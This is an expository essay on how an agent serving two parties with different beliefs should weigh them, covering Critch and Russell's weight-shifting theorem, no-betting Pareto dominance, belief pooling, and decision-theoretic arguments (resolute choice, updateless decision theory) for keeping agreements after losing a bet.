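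| Alice's weight r | What the robot does | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below ⅓ | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Cuts the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above ⅔ | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly r = ⅓ the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than half, so she can't expect more than 20. Bob is in the same position at r = ⅔. For every r, at least one of them expects 20 or less, so no fixed weights can reproduce a plan that each of them expects to be worth 27.

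The algebra behind the fixed μ shows what has changed. If A gives game j a probability of pⱼ and B gives it qⱼ, an agreement that is Pareto optimal by their own priors maximises

Σ(pⱼaⱼ + μqⱼbⱼ).

In game j, the merged agent should maximise aⱼ + μ(qⱼ/pⱼ)bⱼ, which is the term for that game divided by pⱼ. B's weight relative to A's is therefore μqⱼ/pⱼ, which is higher in the games that B thought more likely than A did. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Bob's relative weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 after a red cake and 0.9/0.1 = 9 after a green one.

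### The weight-shifting theorem

Critch and Russell prove a general version of this result for an agent that makes a series of observations and acts after each one. They describe each party's view of the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent learns about the state of the world only through its observations. The parties can disagree about how the world works and about what is good, but both know which policy the agent will follow.

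Let h be the history of the agent's observations and actions so far. Write P_A(h) for the probability that Alice's model gave to those observations, taking the agent's actions as given, and E_A[U_A | h, a] for her expected utility if the agent now takes action a and then continues with its policy. The theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal by the parties' own priors if and only if, for some initial weights w_A and w_B, it always chooses an action that maximises

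w_A P_A(h) E_A[U_A | h, a] + w_B P_B(h) E_B[U_B | h, a].

The agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for her and Bob's to judge what is good for him. It multiplies each party's initial weight by the probability that the party's prior gave to what the agent has observed. As before, a weight of zero is a limiting case.

The proof first uses the convexity argument that produced μ to show that a Pareto optimal policy maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] for some weights that sum to 1.

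Suppose a hidden coin lands on Alice's side with probability w_A and on Bob's with probability w_B. If it lands on Alice's side, the world follows her model and the agent's payoff is her utility. Otherwise, the world follows Bob's model and the payoff is his utility. The expected payoff of any policy in this imaginary world is exactly the weighted sum above, so serving two parties becomes an ordinary problem for one agent with one payoff.

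Such an agent can plan one step at a time, because a plan that is best at the outset is also best after every history that could arise. As it observes the world, it uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that the coin landed on Alice's side. After history h, that probability is proportional to w_A P_A(h), and the probability for Bob's side is proportional to w_B P_B(h). Weighting each party's expected utility by these probabilities gives the formula in the theorem.

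If Alice and Bob start with weights of ½ each, a red cake multiplies hers by 0.9 and his by 0.1. This gives 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green cake reverses these weights. Any initial ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's between 2:9 and 9:2 leads to the same bet.

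If they had made the same independent predictions about a second cake, another red one would move the ratio to 81:1, and a green one would return it to 1:1. Before seeing the first cake, Alice expects her share of the total weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob expects the same for his share, so both find the arrangement attractive.

The weights shift only when the parties predict the observations differently. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the colour, the same factor would have multiplied both weights, and the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem would have been enough. A small shift may leave the agent's choice unchanged. If each party were only 60 per cent confident, a red cake would move the ratio to 3:2, and the robot would still cut the cake. Each would prefer this to the bet, which is worth only 18 at 60 per cent confidence.

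Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns against taking the imaginary coin too literally. The coin links a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose utility ought to count. A red cake is evidence only about the cake's colour, but this link makes it look like evidence that Alice's utility function is the correct one. Critch speculates that a person who acts on a mixture of outlooks might experience this kind of shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

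### What happens if the weights are reset

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob might ask the robot to return to equal weights. He could point out that he and Alice began as equals and no longer disagree about the colour. If the robot agreed, it would cut the cake in half, giving Bob 20 instead of nothing.

But if both parties expect this to happen whatever the colour, their agreement amounts to splitting the cake, and each party's expected value falls from 27 to 20. If only Bob can demand a reset, his expected value rises to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Alice's falls to 0.9 × 20 = 18. A simple agreement to share would give her 20, so she would have no reason to sign.

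Alice and Bob wrote the shift to 9:1 into the policy, so it is not a new bargain, and a robot that carries it out is dynamically consistent. A robot that returned to equal weights would depart from the plan.

Critch and Russell suggest that parties might negotiate more successfully by making the bets in their contracts explicit, provided they "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". Their theorem identifies the policies that the parties would want at the start, but it gives a party that loses its bet no new reason to accept the result. They leave for future work the case where the parties keep some control over the agent after creating it.

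### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem. They put it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time to reach a goal. One simulated party, Principal 1, wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would go where the agent intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

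The agent could always see its own position. Desai and colleagues computed its policy in advance with point-based value iteration, an approximate planning method that calculates good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. The agent's belief about which principal's model was correct served as the weights.

In the first run, moves never failed. The agent initially headed for goal 2, in the top-right corner. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under Principal 1's model and 0.8 under Principal 2's, so it multiplied the ratio of their weights by 1.25 in Principal 1's favour. Eight successes multiplied the ratio by about 6, and at frame 9 the agent turned towards goal 1.

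In the second run, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1's model had ruled out slipping, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Under the theorem, a party permanently loses its influence if something happens that it gave a probability of zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would rate its prospects during each run, because a party that expects little more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each position in the two runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times under the loser's own model and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's prospects looked good until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's disappeared after the first slip.

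Both runs behaved as the theorem predicts, though on a small grid and with simulated parties who had no way to withdraw. The first run also suggests that a losing party may get little warning. This is partly because Desai and colleagues calculated Principal 2's prospects by assuming the ice was slippery, no matter how many moves had succeeded. A real party might have started to worry sooner.

### The case against the bet

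Suppose an onlooker thinks the cake is red with probability p. By the onlooker's figures, the bet is better for Alice than the split only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above ⅔. The bet is better for Bob only if p is below ⅓, so no single probability makes it better for both.

The onlooker can see a loss without having an opinion about the colour. The bet gives the pair a total utility of 30 whatever the colour is, and splitting the cake gives them 40, because the second half is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first. They give up 10 between them because each expects the other to lose the bet.

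Disagreement can do more damage in the coin example. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure of tails and B is 90 per cent sure of heads, so each expects the large prize to go to the other. The policy that was worth 5 to each under a shared prior of one half is now worth 1 to each. The policy that chooses (0, 2) after heads and (2, 0) after tails is worth 1.8 to each, so both prefer it. Whichever way the coin lands, a merged agent that follows the theorem with equal initial weights will hand out a prize of 2 when it could have handed out 10.

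Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a poor country with old traditions that might build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and techniques, and they welcome the end of a way of life they see as backward. The rest expect only a little extra traffic that will leave the traditions they love intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

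The general pattern needs only an uncertain event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Plan a gives c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and plan b does the reverse. A person prefers a to b exactly when

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)] > 0.

The product is positive for someone who thinks E likely and prefers c. It is also positive for someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′, because both factors are then negative. Their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, two people with different probabilities and opposite rankings of some pair of outcomes will agree spuriously about infinitely many pairs of plans.

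This argument applies even if everyone is rational. Mongin argues that an onlooker needs reasons for a judgment, and that people's preference for something isn't itself a reason. The onlooker can use the parties' own reasons, but under spurious unanimity those reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the shared preference gives the onlooker no reason to support it.

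An onlooker who wants to respect every unanimous preference faces a separate mathematical difficulty. Suppose the onlooker uses one probability p for red and one weight r for Alice. The bet then scores 30[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)], while the split scores 20. With equal weights, the bet scores 15 whatever p is. The onlooker favours the bet only if both the probability and the weight lean strongly towards the same person. If p and r are both 0.9, the bet scores 24.6.

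Mongin addressed such cases in general with an impossibility theorem in 1995. Under some technical conditions, an onlooker who obeys Savage's axioms and follows every unanimous strict preference must copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the onlooker must also respect unanimous indifference, no consistent ranking exists.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it doesn't combine one set of beliefs with one utility function. A single utility function over divisions of the cake would rank them in the same order whatever the cake's colour. The robot ranks giving Alice the whole cake as the best division when the cake is red and the worst when it is green.

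### Telling bets from other agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a narrower Pareto principle in 2004, which requires society to follow a unanimous preference only when the parties share the same beliefs about the options concerned. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler explain in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) that, under this principle, society's utilities must be an average of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities an average of their probabilities. If Alice and Bob count equally, society gives red a probability of one half and cuts the cake.

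But people often disagree about the facts and still make a deal that is good for both. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give the example of Agnes, whose start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial investment of $1 million if it fails. She thinks success is 90 per cent likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, puts the chance at 30 per cent. He is still willing to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, since his expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes.

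Their criterion, no-betting Pareto dominance, therefore has two conditions. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one probability distribution that would lead them all to prefer the change if they shared it. The investment meets both conditions, but the cake bet meets only the first.

The criterion also separates the two policies in the coin example. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure of heads and B is 90 per cent sure of tails. Each assigns a value of 9 to the policy that gives out the large prizes and 4.6 to late bargaining under the Nash rule. If both thought the coin was fair, these values would be 5 and 3. They would still prefer the early agreement, so it passes the test.

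With the beliefs reversed, both parties prefer giving out the small prizes over bargaining late, by 1.8 to 1.4. But this agreement fails because no shared probability of heads would make both prefer the small prizes. A would prefer them only if the probability were below ⅙, and B only if it were above ⅚. A merged agent can therefore serve parties who disagree about the coin without wasting their prizes, as long as they also have a reason to agree that doesn't depend on the disagreement.

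Gilboa and colleagues prove that one can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. The required shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected parties, the change increases the weighted sum of their utilities in some state of the world. Alice and Bob's bet fails because, with equal weights, it lowers the weighted sum from 20 to 15 whether the cake is red or green.

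Gilboa and colleagues allow the shared belief to fall outside the range spanned by the parties' own beliefs because, once it is clear that somebody is wrong, everybody might be. Their criterion is therefore cautious, and rejects an apparent improvement only when no single belief could justify it to everyone. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong use a related criterion that considers only probabilities within the parties' range.

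The definition also has a limited purpose. If the cake bet no longer counts as an improvement on the split, that alone doesn't make the split better or justify forbidding the bet. Gilboa and colleagues also assume that everyone has definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition might be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian.

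### Can the parties choose to bet anyway?

Alice and Bob could reply that nobody deceived them. Each knew the other's opinion, thought it was wrong and chose the bet with that in mind. Critch argues that parties who refuse to let the weights shift will miss improvements they both want. An onlooker who knows no more about the cake than Alice and Bob do has little standing to overrule them.

Another defence is theoretical and denies that beliefs are very different from tastes. Suppose Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on the price of oil, with Ann giving a high price a probability of ⅔ and Bill giving it ⅓. This bet has the same equations as a trade in fruit between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas. In Savage's theory, both probabilities and utilities come from a person's choices, so one can treat the probabilities as part of a description of the person's preferences.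 On that view, if the fruit trade is an improvement, so is the bet.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that this position is coherent, but they don't think it fits how people use probabilities. People consult experts about the chance of a war or a recession, and can come to see that an earlier estimate was a mistake, but they don't consult experts to find out whether they like bananas. If Ann and Bill assign different probabilities to the same event, they can't both be right, but one can like apples and the other bananas without either being wrong.

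This answer seems right about what an outsider should count as an improvement. It is a weaker objection to Alice and Bob's own decision to bet, since they are staking their own cake and know the odds they are accepting. It would be different if two guardians made the bet for two children, who could lose cake because of opinions they never held. Even if an onlooker has no reason to welcome the bet, that doesn't release Bob from it once he has lost.

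### Pooling beliefs first

Alice and Bob could instead combine their beliefs into one set of probabilities and have the robot maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The simplest method is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, it gives red a probability of one half, and the robot cuts the cake. Neither loses influence for a bad prediction, but by their own beliefs each gives up a prospect worth 27 for one worth 20.

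A problem with linear pooling is that the group's belief depends on whether it pools before or after seeing new evidence. In the treatment example, one observation moved the two experts' probabilities for the first state from 80 and 20 per cent to about 94 and 50 per cent, which average 72 per cent. If they had averaged their beliefs first, they would have started at 50 per cent, and the same observation would have moved them to 80 per cent.

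Geometric pooling avoids this by raising each party's probabilities to a power that reflects the party's weight, multiplying the results for each state, and rescaling the products to add up to 1. For two equally weighted experts and two states, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the experts' odds. Their initial odds of 4:1 and 1:4 combine to 1:1, and the observation moves this to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If the experts update before pooling, their odds are 16:1 and 1:1, which also combine to 4:1.

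Dietrich (2021) showed in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, given a weak Pareto condition and continuity, a group that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine its members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically.

The drawback of geometric pooling is that the group must sometimes override its members even when their agreement isn't spurious. Suppose Alice gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. They agree about the first outcome, but equal geometric pooling raises its probability to about 0.56. If their utilities are linear in money, the group would then pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first outcome happens, although both members think the ticket is worth only 50 cents. A group that uses geometric pooling therefore can't satisfy the restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa, Samet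 and Schmeidler, which requires linear pooling.

Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and only a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume the other person's was black and answer "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls and the total is even, so averaging their probabilities would give the wrong answer.

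The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then make the same inference as the observer. Pooling is therefore better suited to disagreements that remain after people have shared what they know. For their theorem, Critch and Russell similarly assume that the parties know each other's priors and no longer wish to revise them.

Pooling beliefs and utilities separately also makes the group's choice depend on how finely it describes the possible outcomes. Suppose the group treats "having a stake in the cake bet" as a single outcome. Alice and Bob each value it at 27, so the bet scores 54 and the split scores 40, and the group chooses the bet. If the group instead treats each colour as a separate outcome with probability one half, the bet scores 30 and the group chooses the split.

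More detail can reverse the choice again. Suppose only one half of the cake has a filling, and each person is 90 per cent sure that it is in the half they would receive. A filled half is worth 22 and an unfilled half 2, so each still values their own half at 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 = 20. But once the group includes the filling in its description, the split scores 22 + 2 = 24, wherever the filling is. The bet still scores 30 because the winner gets both halves, so the group now prefers the bet.

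Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, in a chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, discuss group preferences that flip this way as information is refined. A merged agent that judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs doesn't have this problem. At the start, with equal weights, it compares 54 with 40 under all three descriptions and chooses the bet each time.

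## Why should the losing party comply?

Suppose the coin has landed heads. Under the agreement, A gets 10 and B gets 0, but if B can force a new bargain, he gets a lottery worth 1. Before the toss, keeping the agreement was worth 5 to B and bargaining after the toss was worth only 3, but the 5 depended on a prize he can no longer win. Assume that nobody will punish B for reopening the agreement, that he will never deal with A again, and that he can stop the merged agent from acting. Does he have any reason to accept 0?

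The figures of 5 and 3 assume that A and B behave alike, so that after losing the toss either both would keep the agreement or both would reopen it. But perhaps only one of them would. B's expected utility before the toss is then:

| | A would keep it after tails | A would reopen it after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B would keep it after heads | 5 | 2.5 |
| B would reopen it after heads | 5.5 | 3 |

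B does better by half a unit if he is willing to reopen the agreement, whatever A would do, and the same is true of A. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up worse off if both are willing to reopen than if neither is. Before the toss, B has a good reason to want an agreement that binds them both, but it is harder to say why he should keep an agreement that isn't binding.

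### Should new information change the bargain?

Neither party objects when a merged agent uses new evidence to choose better means. A trustee who learns that a company is failing will sell its shares, and both heirs will approve. B could ask why new evidence may change the agent's means but not the terms of the deal. People invented standards of fairness so that those with different aims could cooperate. If the terms no longer serve B, he is bound only by a commitment he made when he knew less.

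The obvious reply is that A and B would each lose 2 ex ante by letting μ follow the coin. In return for his commitment, B also got A's matching commitment to accept 0 after tails. Compared with bargaining after the toss, he risked losing 1 unit on heads for an even chance of gaining 5 on tails. He now wants that unit back because the coin landed heads.

This is a good argument for adopting a policy of not reopening. But the expected loss from reopening was judged before the toss. After heads, changing μ would give B 1 more and A 5 less. B should then comply for his own sake only if an expected benefit judged before the toss can still be a reason to act after it.

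### Counting only what is still to come

On the simplest view of rational choice, the agreement itself gives B no reason to comply. B should compare the outcomes still open to him, and he gets 1 if he breaks the agreement and 0 if he keeps it. An agreement then matters only if breaking it brings a penalty, such as a fine or a bad reputation. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". In the coin example, a fine worth slightly more than 1 unit would make both parties comply, so neither would ever have to pay it.

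Someone who thinks this way can still be dynamically consistent. Decision theorists call a person a sophisticated chooser if she predicts what she will want at each later stage and makes only plans that she will carry out. A sophisticated B knows before the toss that he would reopen after heads, so he never plans to accept 0. But A may know this too. If she keeps her side and B doesn't keep his, she expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 from signing, less than the 3 she could get by waiting. Then she won't sign, and B loses a deal worth 5.

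In a discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, suggested that sophisticated choosers would change how they choose if they could. Before the toss, B would gladly become someone who keeps such agreements, provided A could see the change. Another commenter asked whether this is a defect. A person can consistently believe that it would be useful to become someone who sometimes acts irrationally.

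### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that keeping the agreement can be rational. He compared straightforward maximisers, who do whatever is best for themselves at each point, with constrained maximisers, who keep mutually beneficial agreements when they expect others to do the same, even if they could gain by breaking them. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because other people are willing to deal with them. He concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and to act as one when the time comes.

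The argument depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose A keeps her own agreements and signs only with people she judges will keep theirs. If she refuses to sign, B gets 3 from bargaining late. If she signs, he expects 5 as a constrained maximiser or 5.5 as a straightforward one. Let s be the probability that she judges him correctly. His expected utility is

3 + 2s if he would keep the agreement, and
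3 + 2.5(1 − s) if he would reopen it.

B gains by being trustworthy when s is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent, so A needs to be only slightly better than chance at judging character.

But A may do better to be less selective. She gets 5 by signing with someone who keeps the deal, 2.5 by signing with someone who doesn't, and 3 by waiting. She should therefore sign with anyone who is more than 20 per cent likely to keep it. If half the people she meets are trustworthy, she should reject someone who makes a bad impression only if her impressions are right more than 80 per cent of the time. If they are right less often than that, she does best to sign with everybody, and B then does better as a straightforward maximiser.

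An action might not be rational even if it follows from a disposition that is beneficial to have. A shopkeeper might deter thieves by being the sort of person who would chase one across a motorway, but that doesn't make the chase sensible once a thief has run. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov, took the opposite view, that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in a given situation, then when it arises, "you'd better bloody well do X". This is true almost by definition, since if B reopens the agreement now, he was never the sort of person who complies. But by then he has already benefited from A's trust, and the fact that he wasn't that sort of person doesn't give him a reason to accept 0.

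A more cautious version of Gauthier's view would require people to keep an agreement only if they are still better off than if they had never made it. This justifies compliance in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better if both comply than if both defect. But it doesn't justify B's compliance after heads, because the agreement then gives him nothing, and without it he would have a lottery worth 1. To justify his compliance, a principle has to count the chance he had of winning, even though he lost.

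### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) offers such a principle. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out, so she complies without the threat of a fine. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts her later wishes and plans around them. The case for resolution is practical, since A and B can each have a deal worth 5 if both are resolute and know it, while sophisticated choosers have to settle for 3.

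Individual resolution isn't enough to secure compliance, however. If B thinks that A will keep the agreement whatever he does, his best private plan is to take the 10 after tails and reopen the agreement after heads. That plan is worth 5.5, and he could carry it out resolutely. Resolution supports compliance only if B regards the agreed plan as one that he and A adopted together, and is unwilling to make a different plan behind her back.

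The source of the reason to comply is also unclear. A commenter on Soto's post observed that McClennen sometimes seems to describe an ability to make internal commitments and at other times a sensitivity to how a choice came about. If resolution is an ability to commit, it constrains B's later behaviour, but it doesn't help if he finds he can still reopen the agreement. If it is a sensitivity to history, B can distinguish getting 0 because he lost a bet he accepted from getting 0 because someone took his prize. He then has a reason to comply even though nothing forces him to. But someone who cares only about the utilities still available will say that B has merely added a taste for keeping his word, which the original numbers left out.

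### Paying Omega

Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, gives B a reason that doesn't depend on his having made a plan. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy by its prior, and after an observation does what that policy prescribes. If P(s) is the prior probability of state s and U(π, s) is the agent's utility from policy π in that state, it follows the π that maximises

Σ P(s) U(π, s).

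The agent still learns from its observations, but it doesn't replace P with the updated probabilities and then choose a new policy.

The standard test case is from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing of this until the coin had landed, and you will never meet Omega again. Paying looks like throwing away $100, but judged before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

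½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, one should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. Causal theorists count the effects of an action, and evidential theorists also count what the action indicates about the world. Neither gives any weight to the $10,000, because you already know that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent pays.

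B's position has the same structure if one measures his gains and losses against late bargaining:

| | Cost of complying in the actual case | Gain in the case that didn't happen | Expected gain from the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omega's coin, after tails | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| B's coin, after heads | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The main difference is that Omega would have rewarded you only if you would have paid, whereas A might have accepted 0 after tails no matter what B would have done after heads. If so, B's best policy by his own prior is still to reopen the agreement, and updateless decision theory gives him no reason to comply.

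B has such a reason only if A's decision would tend to match his, perhaps because she can predict him or because they reason in the same way. Let r be the probability that she would do as he does. Using the figures in the first table, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 + 2.5r to B, and being willing to reopen it is worth 5.5 − 2.5r. He should therefore keep it if r is above 0.6. At r = 1, he faces only the original choice between 5 for keeping the agreement and 3 for being willing to reopen it.

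Unlike the person Omega approaches, B signed an agreement. That makes no difference to a purely updateless agent, who would honour any deal that would have been good to make, even if nobody made it. A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys a ticket on your behalf, and it loses. One person thought you would owe him the $100, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you might pay to protect the friendship, and that it wasn't clear whether the neighbour would have handed over the prize if he had won. B can be more confident about what A would have owed him after tails, because they wrote it down.

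### Agreement without communication

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers whether such an agreement is possible between agents in parts of a very large universe that can't affect one another. The agents have different goals and care about what happens elsewhere, but they can't exchange messages or enforce a contract. If they reason alike, though, each agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too.

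In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's aims gives her a utility of 1. Bob's returns diminish, and he gets √(2x) from each person who spends x units on his aims. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Both do better if each spends 2 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, since she then gets 11 and he gets 4.

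In the second case, both maximise Alice's utility plus twice Bob's. Treutlein proves that all cooperating parties must maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. If Alice gave Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gave it a weight of 3, Alice would spend 0.5 units on his aims and Bob would spend 4.5. Bob would still get 4, but Alice would get only 10. The parties must therefore choose the same weights without discussing them. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might serve as a focal point, an answer that people settle on because they expect others to do so.

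The model evaluates each party's prospects at the interim stage, when the party already knows its own values, so no party has to imagine that it has forgotten who it is. Each party still benefits from cooperating because agents with other values exist somewhere and can do things for it. If a party becomes certain that everyone else shares its values, it no longer has anything to gain from trade.

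B knows that the coin landed heads, so his compliance can't be evidence that A is accepting 0 after tails. It could be evidence about what people in other pairs do. If there were many similar pairs and B cared about the aims of everyone in his role, he might give up 1 because he expected those who lost after tails in other pairs to give up their claims too. He would then be trading for something that actually happens. But if he cares only about the outcome in his own pair, Treutlein's argument gives him no reason to comply.

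Treutlein also sets aside B's temptation to reconsider by assuming that the parties can commit themselves and won't change the compromise when they learn more about their situation. This would be reasonable if they could bind themselves or never learned enough to matter, but B has learned enough to regret his deal.

### Which earlier moment counts?

If B accepts that he should act on the policy he would have chosen before the evidence arrived, he still has to know which evidence that means, because evidence often arrives in stages.

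Let q be the probability that A and B both give to heads. The agreement is worth 10q to A, while late bargaining is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. She gains from signing if q is above ⅙. For B, the agreement is worth 10(1 − q) and late bargaining is worth 5 − 4q, so he gains if q is below ⅚. The agreement benefits both of them anywhere between those limits:

| Probability of heads | A: agreement | A: late bargaining | B: agreement | B: late bargaining |
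| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 7 | 3.8 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

If a clue makes heads 70 per cent likely, the deal becomes worse for B, but he would still accept it. At 90 per cent, he would refuse it and insist on terms that gave him something if the coin lands heads.

A and B might sign when the probability of heads is 50 per cent, then glimpse the coin in the air and raise their estimate to 90 per cent. The coin lands heads, and B loses. A says that B would have accepted the agreement before he knew the result. B replies that he would have rejected it just before he knew the result, after the glimpse. Both are right, so telling B to act on his earlier policy can't settle the dispute until they agree which earlier moment counts.

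*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* similarly asks where the probabilities of one half in the calculation come from if Omega has already told you how its coin landed. If you calculate from before the meeting, you include possibilities that you can now rule out. For example, a commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused to pay Omega. If you think you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33 per cent. Someone who once thought No-mega the more likely visitor would therefore refuse to pay Omega if they used that early prior, but would pay if they used what they knew just after Omega appeared and before it announced the result.

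### Why not go back further?

If B must set aside what he learned from the toss, perhaps he must also set aside what he learned earlier. Suppose A and B know that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, so B sensibly refuses to sign. Earlier, they knew only that the coin was loaded, and thought either direction equally likely. At that time the agreement was worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 to each of them, and late bargaining was worth 3. If B should behave as if he had signed then, A can claim her whole prize under an agreement that he refused when she actually offered it.

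*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) gives a more extreme case with two machines, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega gave one of them control of the universe depending on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is odd, so the paperclip machine is in charge and can make 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple machine would have been in charge and could have made 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. The staple machine asks for control, arguing that before they knew the digit, both would have agreed to exchange control.

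Unlike a coin toss, the digit couldn't have come out differently. The machines were uncertain only because they hadn't done the calculation. Dai asks "how far are we supposed to push this?", since one could also ask what deal the paperclip machine would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. He sees the same difficulty for two people building an AI together. They could fix the weights on their utility functions now, though those weights will probably look wrong later, or let the AI bargain on their behalf once it knows more. If they should bargain from ignorance, it isn't clear why they should bargain from their current ignorance rather than from an even greater one.

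Some people would treat observations and calculations differently. On this view, B should keep deals that he would have made before seeing the coin, but nobody should honour a deal that made sense only because they hadn't yet done some arithmetic. A commenter on Soto's post favoured this position because it never discourages anyone from thinking clearly. Soto doubted that the distinction was sharp enough and pointed out that other agents might not respect it.

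There is also an argument against drawing the line there. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supposes that you must write a decision procedure before you can calculate the digit, but that the procedure can calculate it later. If you now think odd and even equally likely, you would want the procedure to pay up even when it has a proof that it lost. One commenter on Dai's post first thought that the paperclip machine should keep control, because the loser has nothing to offer once both machines know the digit. The commenter changed their mind several times and no longer knew the right answer, and Dai admitted to being similarly unsure.

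Soto argues that there is no general answer to how much information an agent should ignore. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to stand firm or give way, and they collide, with bad results for both, if neither gives way. A player who watches the other before responding can avoid a collision, but an opponent who expects this can win by committing to stand firm. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other, and they collide if both do. Responding to new information helps an agent in some situations and exposes it to exploitation in others, and the agent has to use its prior to judge which situation is more likely.

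Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of this approach to decision theory, objected that updateless agents can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so they don't need to avoid information. Soto agreed, but replied that their earlier selves still have to decide which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and may then fail to cooperate even though each follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

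A and B could fail in this way after they glimpse the coin. If A uses the probabilities from before the glimpse and B uses those from after it, she will insist on the 10 and he will insist on a new bargain. If neither concedes, they may end up at the disagreement point with nothing. They could both adopt updateless decision theory and still disagree about which probabilities to use.

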